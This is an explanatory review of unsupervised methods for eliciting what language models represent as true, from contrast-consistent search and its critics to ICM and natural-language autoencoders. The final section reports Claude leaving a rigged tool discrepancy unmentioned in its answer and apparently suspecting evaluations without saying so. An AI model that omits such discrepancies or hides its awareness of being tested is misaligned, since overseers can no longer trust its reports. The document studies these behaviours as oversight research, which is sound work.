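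In 2021 ARC's Christiano gave ELK perhaps a 50% chance of being solvable in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. Nearly five years later, no one had found a solution or proved that one is impossible.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. *Returning to ARC* gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman. It presents ARC's work as a backup for that case, with about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. Christiano now thinks most alignment research should aim at scientific understanding, with a small share left for fundamentally new methods like ARC's.

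## Contrast-consistent search and its missing baselines

The obvious way to keep a reporter from simulating its human labellers is to train it without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a method for this, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They set aside the worst-case standard of ARC's report and asked what works on existing models.

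A statement and its negation can't both be true, and they can't both be false. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to follow this rule in a model's hidden states, so they searched for a direction that does.

### Training a probe on contrast pairs

CCS starts with questions that have two possible answers. The researcher writes each question out twice, once with each answer, to make a contrast pair. For example, if the question is whether the sentiment of "I loved this movie." is positive or negative, the first version ends with "positive" and the second with "negative". One version must be right, but CCS doesn't use labels showing which.

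The researcher runs both versions through the model and records the hidden state of the last token in each, h⁺ for the first answer and h⁻ for the second. These states differ in truth, but they also differ in the final word, and the final word obeys the same logic. A probe that gave probability 1 to every text ending in "positive" and 0 to every text ending in "negative" would never contradict itself, and it would reveal nothing about truth. To remove the word's effect, Burns and colleagues subtract the average state for each answer:

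h̃⁺ = h⁺ − μ⁺ and h̃⁻ = h⁻ − μ⁻,

where μ⁺ is the average of h⁺ over all the questions and μ⁻ the average of h⁻. Suppose one of the numbers in the state equals 3 because the text ends in "positive", plus 1 if that answer is true or minus 1 if it is false. (These values are invented.) It is then 4 for favourable reviews and 2 for unfavourable ones. If there are equally many of each, the average is 3, and subtracting it leaves 1 for true answers and −1 for false ones.

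A linear probe, p = sigmoid(w·h̃ + b), turns the two states into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that each version is true. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all the pairs:

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. By itself it would allow the probe to answer 0.5 every time, so the confidence loss pushes the smaller probability towards zero. The confidence loss wouldn't work alone either, because a probe could satisfy it by calling everything false. Some possible outputs for the film review have these losses:

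| Probe's output | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours "positive" | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Favours "negative" | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rejects both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Accepts both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

In the top row, for example, the consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² and the confidence loss is 0.2². To answer the question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives "positive" a probability of 0.85.

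The first two rows have the same loss and opposite answers. Training can therefore sort the questions into two groups, but it can't determine which group should get the answer "positive". Burns and colleagues used the correct answers to score both labellings on each test set, then reported the higher accuracy. An appendix describes a way to choose a labelling without the correct answers. If two statements fall into opposite groups, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. The group that contains this new statement is the false one. Burns and colleagues didn't test this method, which works only if the model also represents the truth of the combined statement.

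### Results on ten datasets

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. The datasets covered sentiment, news topics, inference between sentences, story endings, reading comprehension and everyday physical reasoning. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), balanced the answers, and used 60% for training and 40% for testing. They phrased each question about nine ways, trained each probe ten times from random starting weights, and kept the run with the lowest loss.

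They compared CCS with zero-shot prompting, which asks the model the question directly and takes the more probable answer. Many models favour one answer whatever the question, so they calibrated this baseline by moving the threshold until each answer came up half the time. The ceiling was a supervised probe trained on the correct answers. These are the accuracies, together with those of a simpler unsupervised method, the top principal component:

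| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Top principal component | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 65.3 | 90.5 |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |

The mean leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. On the other five models, CCS beat calibrated prompting by four points, and its accuracy varied about half as much across question wordings. It closed about a quarter of the gap between prompting and the supervised probe. But nearly two-thirds of its lead comes from T5, whose direct answers were little better than guessing. Without T5, the lead would be just under two points.

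Burns and colleagues mainly wanted evidence that CCS finds a general representation of truth, more than they wanted to beat the model's own answers, so they trained it on one dataset and tested it on the others. A probe trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset, so CCS had not merely learned which answer is more common in a particular dataset. The test is a little more generous than it looks, though, because they normalised each dataset separately and, as they describe the evaluation, took the better labelling of each test set. A probe that was right about 75% of reviews and wrong about 75% of news topics would therefore score 75% on both.

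"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" also looks for cases where CCS recovers information that the model's output doesn't show. One test puts the answer in the middle of the text ("The following movie review expresses a positive sentiment:", followed by the review) and uses a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in hidden words. CCS classified 93.7% of the Amazon reviews correctly from the last token's hidden state, compared with 71.6% for a score based on the model's output at that token. This is good evidence that hidden states can hold information that the output at the same position doesn't show, but it comes from one easy dataset and an output that nobody would normally use to answer the question.

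### The misleading prefix

The test closest to the ELK problem used a prefix of absurd answers, such as that Americans live for 10 years and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. A model trained to continue text might imitate these answers even if it represented the correct ones internally.

The prefix had little effect on most of the models, and GPT-J's accuracy rose. On UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained to answer questions, calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Burns and colleagues took this as evidence that CCS can work when a model's output is unreliable.

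Burns and colleagues report in a footnote that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop in accuracy isn't evidence that the model represented the correct answers and imitated falsehoods anyway. They suggest that accuracy may have fallen just because the prefix was unlike the model's usual input. On film reviews, they found that UnifiedQA had become less likely to answer "positive" or "negative" and more likely to produce irrelevant words, many of them numbers, apparently because several answers in the prefix were numbers. They read this as a sign that the model was imitating its context. That may be right, but copying the form of earlier answers is confusion about the task, which is different from stating something the model represents as false.

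CCS also stayed accurate only in UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the input and produced the 83.8% result. With hidden states from the decoder, which writes the answer, CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as much as prompting did. The prefix therefore disrupted the decoder more than the encoder, which matters when choosing a layer to probe. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test CCS on models that actively lie, because they knew of no suitable test.

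### Contrast pairs and principal components

An early criticism of contrast-consistent search (CCS) was that its accuracy comes mostly from the contrast pairs rather than the consistency loss it is named for. The figures in the original paper support this. One method takes the difference h̃⁺ − h̃⁻ for every pair, finds the direction along which these differences vary most (the top principal component), and splits the pairs at zero. It uses neither of the two CCS losses, yet it averaged 70.1% accuracy, only 1.1 points less than CCS. Another clustering method averaged 70.2%.

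The methods are more alike than they seem. CCS chooses the first answer when p⁺ is greater than p⁻. Because a sigmoid always rises, this happens exactly when w·h̃⁺ is greater than w·h̃⁻, so b drops out and only the sign of w·(h̃⁺ − h̃⁻) matters. Both methods therefore classify in the same way and differ only in how they choose w. Even that choice is similar. If u = w·h̃⁺ and v = w·h̃⁻, both of which average zero after normalisation, the quantity that the principal component maximises is

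Var(u − v) = E[u²] + E[v²] − 2E[uv],

where E is the average over pairs and w has a fixed length. The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, much like confidence, and the last term adds to the total when the two scores have opposite signs, much like consistency.

Schouten and Bloem tested the two losses separately on Llama-2-7b, using five datasets on which CCS worked well. Accuracy stayed between 81% and 100% with only the confidence loss, which Burns and colleagues had introduced to rule out a trivial solution. It fell to between 60% and 70% with only the consistency loss, which gives the method its name. Schouten and Bloem explain that the consistency loss is easy to satisfy along a direction in which the hidden states hardly vary, because both probabilities are then close to 0.5 and add up to about one. The confidence loss steers the probe away from such directions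 and towards the top principal components.

But Schouten and Bloem also found a setting where the principal component is no substitute for CCS. They compared probes on the answer token, which Burns and colleagues had used, with probes on the full stop after it. (The CCS figures are medians over several random starts.)

| Dataset | CCS, answer | Principal component, answer | CCS, full stop | Principal component, full stop |
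|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100 | 100 | 92 | 56 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Cities | 99 | 99 | 98 | 51 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 | 94 | 93 | 53 |
| IMDB film reviews | 87 | 87 | 88 | 87 |

The two methods perform almost equally on the answer token. On the full stop, the principal component performs close to chance on three of the five datasets, presumably because the largest difference between the two states there reflects something other than truth. The claim that contrast pairs account for most of the performance therefore holds for the original experiments but not in general.

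The particular formula matters less than the general aim. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, got almost the same probe from a different loss function. Schouten and Bloem replaced both losses with the requirement that w·(h̃⁺ + h̃⁻) be small relative to the size of the individual scores. This problem has an exact solution, which does about as well as CCS and doesn't depend on random starting weights. This helps in practice because CCS accuracy on one of their harder datasets had a standard deviation of 14 points across starts.

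### Probes with no training

The most detailed check of the method is Fabien Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), to which Collin Burns replied in the comments. Roger tested UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. Some results supported the original paper. A single CCS probe trained on all the datasets did about as well as separate probes for each, so CCS wasn't just relying on a different pattern in every dataset.

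The original study compared CCS with prompting and with a supervised probe, but not with an untrained probe. Roger tested probes with the random weights that CCS starts from, and they averaged about 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets.

A random probe can do this well because of the way the evaluation chooses a side. A direction w and its opposite −w are equally likely to come up, and if one gets 75% of the questions right, the other gets 25%. On average, random directions must therefore score 50%. Reporting the better of the two labellings turns every 25% into 75%:

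reported accuracy = max(a, 1 − a),

where a is the accuracy before any swap. The choice uses one bit of information from the test answers, since it settles a single yes-or-no question.

The one bit of information used to choose the better labelling can't by itself explain 75% accuracy. If a probe answered 400 test questions by tossing a coin, choosing the better labelling would raise its average score only to about 52%. The rest must come from the hidden states. In normalised contrast pairs from easy datasets, true and false answers are so far apart that many arbitrary directions separate them fairly well.

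Burns agreed that later work should use this baseline, but disagreed about what the result meant. In Burns's view, if random directions often work, that is further evidence that truth is prominent in the hidden states. Burns wasn't surprised that they worked on film reviews or in UnifiedQA, which was trained on question answering, but doubted that they would work for most models and datasets. Burns also read Roger's plot as showing an improvement in accuracy from 75% to 95%, which is large because it cuts the error rate from 25% to 5%.

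That is a fair defence of CCS on the easy datasets, but not of its 71.2% average, which includes hard datasets too. Without random probes on the same ten datasets, nobody can tell how much of the 21 points above guessing came from training the probe. Roger's control used a random probe on a trained network, the reverse of Zhang and Bowman's trained probe on a random network, and in both cases the right baseline was much higher than chance.

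### Twenty probes at right angles

Burns and colleagues hoped that a model would have only a few truth-like features, so that a little extra information could pick out the model's own view. Roger tested this by training CCS repeatedly, each time requiring the new direction to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Iterative nullspace projection uses the same procedure with supervised classifiers. Accuracy declined only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, for example, the first probe got 92% and the second 91%.

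Roger concluded that there were at least 20 candidates for the model's beliefs. Combinations of them often worked too, so picking one out would take at least 20 bits of information. Burns replied that the paper had never claimed to find a unique direction, and asked whether the 20 probes behaved differently. If they all sorted the questions the same way, they would be equivalent for practical purposes. This could happen because many different boundaries can separate two well-separated clusters in a space with a thousand dimensions.

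Suppose every true answer has the hidden state (1, 1, 1) and every false one has (−1, −1, −1). The three coordinate directions are orthogonal, and a probe along any one of them classifies the answers perfectly, but all three carry the same information. The number of orthogonal probes is therefore a poor measure of the number of features.

Roger also projected out the direction between the average true state and the average false state, and both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50% accuracy. Burns took this as a sign that there is just one truth-like feature, but that doesn't follow either, because removing this direction makes the two averages equal, which by the theorem in *LEACE* defeats any linear classifier, however many features there were to begin with. One commenter illustrated this with artificial data in which two separate features each predicted the label and a single projection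 removed both.

Roger's post reports how accurate the 20 probes were but not how often they agreed. Comparing their answers question by question would be more informative, especially on questions where human beliefs differ from the truth.

### Consistency on new questions

If CCS works because it finds a consistent direction, its probabilities should remain consistent on questions it wasn't trained on. Roger compared its loss on test questions with that of a probe that always answers p. For such a probe the loss is

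p² + (2p − 1)²,

which is lowest at p = 0.4, where it equals 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.2. The test loss of CCS was sometimes higher than this. The original paper had illustrated the method with a histogram of confident, well-separated answers, but these were answers to the training questions. Burns acknowledged that the caption should have made this clear and corrected it.

On test questions, the probe often judged both answers true or both false, but it could still choose correctly. If it gives the right answer 0.95 and the wrong one 0.70, it chooses the right answer, even though the loss for that pair is about 0.91, far higher than the loss from the constant guess. Roger attributes the poor test loss to overfitting and recommends more data or stronger penalties on large weights. The histogram came from the smallest dataset, which had only 300 training questions for hidden states of 1,024 numbers.

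Burns replied that accuracy matters more than loss, and that the distinction between training and test data matters less for an unsupervised method. A researcher who wants answers to questions beyond human ability can include those questions in the training set. Another commenter objected that papers on unsupervised learning usually do have a test set.

Burns's reply is reasonable if the aim is only to sort a fixed list of questions. But CCS had no labels to show that its direction represented truth, so it relied mainly on the theoretical argument that truth is consistent. That argument doesn't support a probe that is accurate but inconsistent on new questions, and measuring the probe's accuracy requires labels. Even consistency would be weak support, because researchers later proved that a probe for an arbitrary feature can also satisfy the CCS loss.

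Roger also found that in GPT-J, adding "That's right!" or a request for a judgement after the answer greatly reduced the accuracy of CCS on the last layer but did not affect supervised probes. CCS did better eight layers earlier. Roger tentatively suggested that GPT-J's last layer keeps mainly the information used to predict the next token. Burns noted that this fits the misleading-prefix results, where CCS also worked better in layers further from the output.

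### Balanced training sets

Burns and colleagues also used labels before training, to balance the datasets so that each answer was correct equally often. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) points out that balancing requires knowing the correct answers, and reports that CCS can fail when the training set is unbalanced.

The reason is that the normalisation step, which is meant to remove the effect of the final word, can also remove the information about truth. In the invented example, the state held 4 when "positive" was the true answer and 2 when it was false. If every review is favourable, the value is always 4, so subtracting the average leaves zero.

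Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found this explanation only partly right. They trained CCS on Llama 3.1 8B to judge solutions to school mathematics problems. When every training solution was correct, CCS did significantly worse than with a balanced set, as expected. When every solution was wrong, it did about as well as with a balanced set or better, which the explanation would not predict.

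They also tried a more realistic task, telling safe computer commands from malicious ones, where a real training set would contain few attacks or none. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no unsupervised method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A probe trained on labels from an easy, unrelated task, deciding which of two numbers is larger, reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama but 0.67 on the smaller one.

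Canavan and colleagues report random probes alongside CCS. But for the fully unsupervised methods, they use the test labels to choose which side of the probe counts as true. In practice, one could make that choice using a few easy questions with known answers, as long as the same side also counts as true on the hard questions.

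## Unsupervised methods that found random words and other people's opinions

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to be as consistent. But in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that every yes/no property of a question can satisfy the CCS loss. They also built datasets in which CCS picked out a random word, or the opinion of a fictional character, Alice, instead of the correct answer.

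### Two theorems about the loss

Let h be any yes/no feature of a question, coded as 1 or 0. It could be whether the question has an even number of letters. Suppose a probe outputs p⁺ = h for the first half of each contrast pair and p⁻ = 1 − h for the second half. Then

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

confidence loss = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, since either h or 1 − h is 0

probe's answer = ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h.

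This probe has the lowest possible loss, and its answers reveal only whether the number of letters is even. (A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so a real probe could only get very close.)

The second theorem shows that any probe, however imperfect, can be altered to sort the questions into any two groups without changing its loss. The alteration replaces both of the probe's probabilities p with 1 − p wherever its answer disagrees with the desired sorting.

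This requires a small correction to the original confidence loss, which measures only how close the smaller probability is to 0 and ignores how close either probability is to 1. If a probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2, the flipped probe outputs 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency loss is 0.01 for both probes, but the original confidence loss is 0.04 for the first and 0.01 for the flipped one. The corrected confidence loss squares the smallest distance to either 0 or 1, which gives 0.01 for both.

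Neither theorem shows that training will find such a probe, or even that a linear probe can express it. For most features h, probably no weighted sum of the hidden state comes close to h. The theorems allow the probe to be any function, as did the information-theoretic critics of linguistic probing, and they have the same limitation. Farquhar and colleagues accept this and conclude only that if CCS does find truth, the loss can't be the reason. Something about the model, the prompt or the training procedure would have to make truth easier to find than other features, and only experiments can show whether it does.

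### "Banana" and "Shed"

Their experiments used film reviews, yes/no questions about a passage, and topic classification. The largest of their three models was DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters. They trained each probe from 50 random starts and reported all 50 results, whereas Burns and colleagues kept only the run with the lowest loss.

The simplest experiment added "Banana" to the end of half the film reviews, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the end of the other half. Both versions of a review got the same word, so one might end "positive. Banana" and the other "negative. Banana". On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods classified the reviews well without the extra words, but their accuracy fell to 50% with them. The top principal component and a standard clustering method now predicted the random word instead. CCS's results varied with its starting weights, but many runs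 predicted the word perfectly. A supervised probe could still classify the reviews, so the hidden states still contained their sentiment.

It is puzzling that CCS could do this. A probe that detected "Banana" would give both versions of a review the same probability, which the consistency loss penalises heavily. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, offer an explanation. Suppose the model also represents the combination of the answer and the final word, as one number in the hidden state (with invented values):

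| Text ends with | Number |
|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 |
| negative. Banana | −1 |
| positive. Shed | −1 |
| negative. Shed | 1 |

The two versions of any review now have opposite values, as the consistency loss requires. Subtracting the average for each answer changes nothing, because both averages are already zero. A probe that reads this number will answer "positive" for every Banana review and "negative" for every Shed review.

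Whether "positive" is true depends on the combination of the answer and the review's sentiment, just as this number depends on the combination of the answer and the final word. The loss therefore doesn't favor truth or the number, and CCS tends to learn whichever varies more in the hidden states.

The effect wasn't universal. In the topic task on Chinchilla, the principal component mostly still predicted the right answer, and a version of T5 trained to follow instructions was less affected throughout. Adding "banana" to the end of reviews was artificial, but a real dataset might mix questions beginning with "what" and "why", and a researcher might never think to check whether the probe had sorted them by that difference.

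### Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues also tested a more realistic distraction, another person's opinion. They introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, then randomly added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The prompt ended with "I think it is" and one of the two answers. On Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. The instruction-trained T5 showed a similar result only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

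This may have nothing to do with representing Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a feature for whether the two opinion words in the prompt match would produce the same results. A model wouldn't need any notion of who Alice is to register whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the last word.

Their next experiment had no such word for a probe to match. The prompt gave three worked examples in which Alice chose between two topics for a text. In the altered version, Alice gave the wrong topic for every text about a company because, according to the prompt, she disliked capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. Farquhar and colleagues used only the other half to decide which side of the probe counted as correct, so that mistakes on company texts would be counted as such. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's answer on companies, although they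 did well on the other topics. The other unsupervised methods usually gave the right topic.

Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce this on three smaller models. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were accurate about companies and none consistently gave Alice's answer. The model's own accuracy on companies fell from 96% to 39% when the examples showed Alice avoiding the word. Most probes therefore stayed accurate when the output didn't, which is close to what Burns and colleagues had hoped CCS could do. But the output's accuracy on other topics also fell, from 98% to 62%, so part of the drop was probably a general loss of accuracy. Laurito and colleagues suspect that a 7-billion-parameter model doesn't represent Alice's attitude clearly enough for a probe to find it. If so, probes will be more likely to find Alice's attitude instead of the correct answer as models improve.

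It is also unclear which answer counts as correct. In the company experiment, the text to be judged was a report of what Alice says, and Alice names the wrong topic. In the film experiment, everyone copies Alice, so the speaker who says "I think it is" presumably does too. A probe that gave Alice's answer may therefore have judged the sentence correctly, which weakens the claim that the probes missed the truth. That doesn't help a researcher who wanted to know about the review, because the method doesn't specify which question the probe should answer.

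### Ordinary changes of wording

Farquhar and colleagues also tried three prompts that a researcher might naturally write for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The plain version asked whether an answer was true or false. The "literal" version added instructions to read each question literally and avoid common myths, and the "professor" version gave the same instructions to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods did poorly with the plain prompt and better with the other two. Results on the smaller models were less systematic.

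Laurito and colleagues found too much variation on TruthfulQA to draw a conclusion, but saw a similar pattern with Mistral-7B on CommonClaim, another set of true and false statements:

| Method | Plain | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| Top principal component | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| Supervised probe | 81 | 81 | 81 |

The supervised probe's accuracy is the same for all three prompts, so the information was about equally available each time, but its prominence changed. A researcher without labels could not tell that the plain prompt was the worst.

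In their last experiment, Farquhar and colleagues compared the answers of CCS with those of the top principal component, which ignores consistency. If two independent methods are each right 80% of the time, they agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the questions. CCS and the principal component always agreed more often than independent methods would. That is weak evidence that consistency contributes nothing, because any two reasonable methods tend to fail on the same hard questions. The algebra that relates the two methods is better evidence of how similar they are.

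### The identification problem

CCS tests only one kind of consistency. A better method might also require that a conjunction be true only when both its parts are, or that paraphrases get the same answer. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a language model predict text from the internet. Stricter consistency tests would exclude features that represent inconsistent beliefs, but features for any consistent set of beliefs would still pass. The identification problem is to tell which of these features, if any, represents the model's own beliefs.

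It is a version of the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator. Farquhar and colleagues compare it to a 2019 theorem on the limits of finding the separate factors behind a dataset without supervision.

In 2022 Burns proposed listing all of a model's truth-like features and working out which one represents the model's own beliefs. He assumed there are only a few such features. With 16 candidates, for example, four well-chosen yes/no questions with known answers could be enough to single one out.

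Farquhar and colleagues expect many more candidates than that, but the main difficulty may be that even two could be impossible to tell apart. A feature for what a well-informed person believes differs from one for what the model represents as true only on questions the person gets wrong, and nobody can label those questions. The right feature may also not exist, since a model trained only to predict human text might store its "own" view in the same way as everyone else's, or have no view of its own.

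They had hoped to use CCS to build a deception detector. They ended up more than 95% confident that CCS wouldn't directly help anyone carry out an alignment strategy, and about 70% confident of the same for unsupervised consistency methods in general. They also wrote statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, to test whether CCS would report those beliefs, but the resulting probes were inconsistent and had low accuracy. Most of them still gave a 90–95% probability that CCS sometimes finds other people's beliefs, which seems high given that the most direct test had failed.

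### Normalising each cluster separately

Laurito and colleagues proposed a fix for the distracting features, the simpler part of the problem. They average the hidden states of the two halves of each contrast pair and cluster these averages. Then they subtract the average state for each answer within each cluster, rather than across the whole dataset as Burns and colleagues did.

In the example above, suppose the clusters separate the Banana reviews from the Shed reviews. Among the Banana reviews, the number is always 1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", so subtracting the cluster's average for each label leaves zero, which removes the distraction. The difference between true and false statements remains, because only about half of the Banana reviews are favourable.

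These are the accuracies on film reviews for Mistral-7B:

| Distraction | Method | One average for all reviews | Separate averages by cluster | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random words | Top principal component | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's stated opinion | Top principal component | 68 | 69 | 85 |

Three of the four results improved greatly, and the pattern was similar on most of the other five models, though clustering made things worse on Microsoft's Phi-2 in the Alice experiment. But the method can also remove truth. A review's sentiment, like the distraction, is the same in both halves of a pair, so the clusters might separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. Subtracting the averages would then erase truth, as it can with an unbalanced training set. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge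 that the method assumes the averaged states contain no information related to the knowledge they are looking for. It therefore helps when the distraction is more prominent than the review's sentiment, but could otherwise do harm.

Clustering made almost no difference to the results for the three prompt wordings. Laurito and colleagues say their method doesn't separate a model's knowledge from knowledge it simulates, so it doesn't help with the identification problem.

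### Labels that predict one another

A more ambitious successor doesn't use probes at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label a whole dataset so that each label is easy to predict from the others. Several of them work at Anthropic, and Burns was among them. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for the set of labels with the highest score

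U = α × Σ log P(label | example, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions,

where P is the model's own probability and α a weight, initially 50. The sum measures mutual predictability. Contradictions are simple clashes, such as calling two different answers to the same sum correct.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims, shown here with two of the possible sets of labels:

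| Claim | Labels A | Labels B |
|---|---|---|
| Lying is more harmless than honesty | False | True |
| Honesty is more harmless than lying | True | False |
| Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code | False | True |
| Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests | True | False |

Neither set contains a contradiction, so CCS could not distinguish them. ICM selects A because the model has learned from ordinary text what "harmless" and "true" mean, and gives A's labels a higher probability. Researchers therefore don't have to decide afterwards which side counts as true.

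No computer could check every possible set of labels, so the search proceeds step by step:

1. Give random labels to about eight examples.
2. Pick another example and give it the label the model considers most likely, given the labels so far.
3. Resolve any contradictions this creates, changing older labels if that raises the score.
4. Keep the change if the score went up. If it went down, keep it only with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on.

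They then fine-tuned the model on the labels it had produced. The CCS figures below are for the best layer and the better of the two labellings.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Fine-tuned on reference or human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to maths problems | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The comparison with CCS is uneven, because ICM fine-tunes the model while CCS only fits a linear probe to it. The comparison with the last column is fairer and more impressive. The results were so close that Wen and colleagues suspected a leak, and one of them replicated the result with separate code. They also tested labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had randomly placed errors, and these worked less well.

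They present mutual predictability as their answer to Farquhar and colleagues. It is a stronger condition than negation consistency because the labels must all fit one concept that the model can infer from examples. But "what Alice thinks" is also such a concept, and after a few labels that match Alice's opinions, the rest are very easy to predict.

Two of their results count against the simplest kind of human simulator. A model that imitated typical internet users would repeat the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. And ICM was about 80% accurate at telling which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with 60% for the five people they hired. But neither test can separate what the model represents as true from what it expects a well-informed person to say, because experts knew the answers to TruthfulQA and the bloggers had stated their own gender.

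Wen and colleagues also built a task to make ICM fail. They labeled the poem that mentioned the sun as the better of two, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. It can find a concept only if the concept is already prominent for the model and the prompt points to it.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account that fits this. It treats coherence as favouring whatever the pretrained model already assigns high probability, and argues that this works well because pretrained models are the best available approximation to the process that generated their data. For ICM, that process is mostly human writing, so the argument gives no reason to expect coherent labels to be right where people are systematically wrong.

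### Tests with more prominent features

Canavan and colleagues tested whether prominent features could also mislead these newer methods. They replaced ICM with a similar method that takes less compute. It labels examples by prompting, then uses those labels as examples in the next round, and its labels are about as accurate as ICM's. They compared it with CCS, principal components and a probe trained on an easy labelled task.

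In one test, Canavan and colleagues had the model judge solutions to maths problems after adding an irrelevant feature to half of them. When the feature was a character who agreed with the solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points. Most lost less than 5 points when it was extra punctuation, and less than 2 when it was a change of tense.

Another test used public statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked which statements were factually correct, the labels from every method except combinations of many principal components matched political leaning better than accuracy. This is a harsh test, because the politics of a short quotation are often clearer than its accuracy. But people would want an unsupervised method for cases like this, and nothing in the output would show them that the labels tracked politics instead of accuracy. When the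 prompt asked about sexual explicitness in online comments, most methods detected toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. The exception was the relative of ICM.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should give confident predictions on the maths and uncertain ones on the opinions. Several methods ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but all of them gave nearly as confident predictions on the opinions. Adding labels from an easy task, or combining many probes by vote, helped in some cases but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues also briefly tried cluster normalisation, which didn't change their conclusions.

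### Describing hidden states in words

The most recent successor drops the search for a truth direction. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of language models at Anthropic. One model, the verbaliser, receives a hidden state h and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover h. Training adjusts both to minimise the average of

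‖h − reconstructor(verbaliser(h))‖²,

the squared distance between the original state and the reconstruction. Their pairs recovered 60–80% of the variation in the hidden states.

A single direction isn't labeled, so a researcher has to guess whether it means "true", "Alice thinks so" or "Banana". A description can mention all three separately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to use a calculation tool on a problem whose answer was 491, but rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and a separate method of tracing the computation supported this.

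They also looked for signs that Claude suspected a test without saying so. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions suggested this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 Claude never voiced it. In ordinary coding sessions the rate was 4%, or two sessions, both about designing evaluations. Since nobody can observe what Claude believed, they checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It fell or stayed level when they made the test prompts more realistic, and rose when they shifted the hidden states towards "this is a test".

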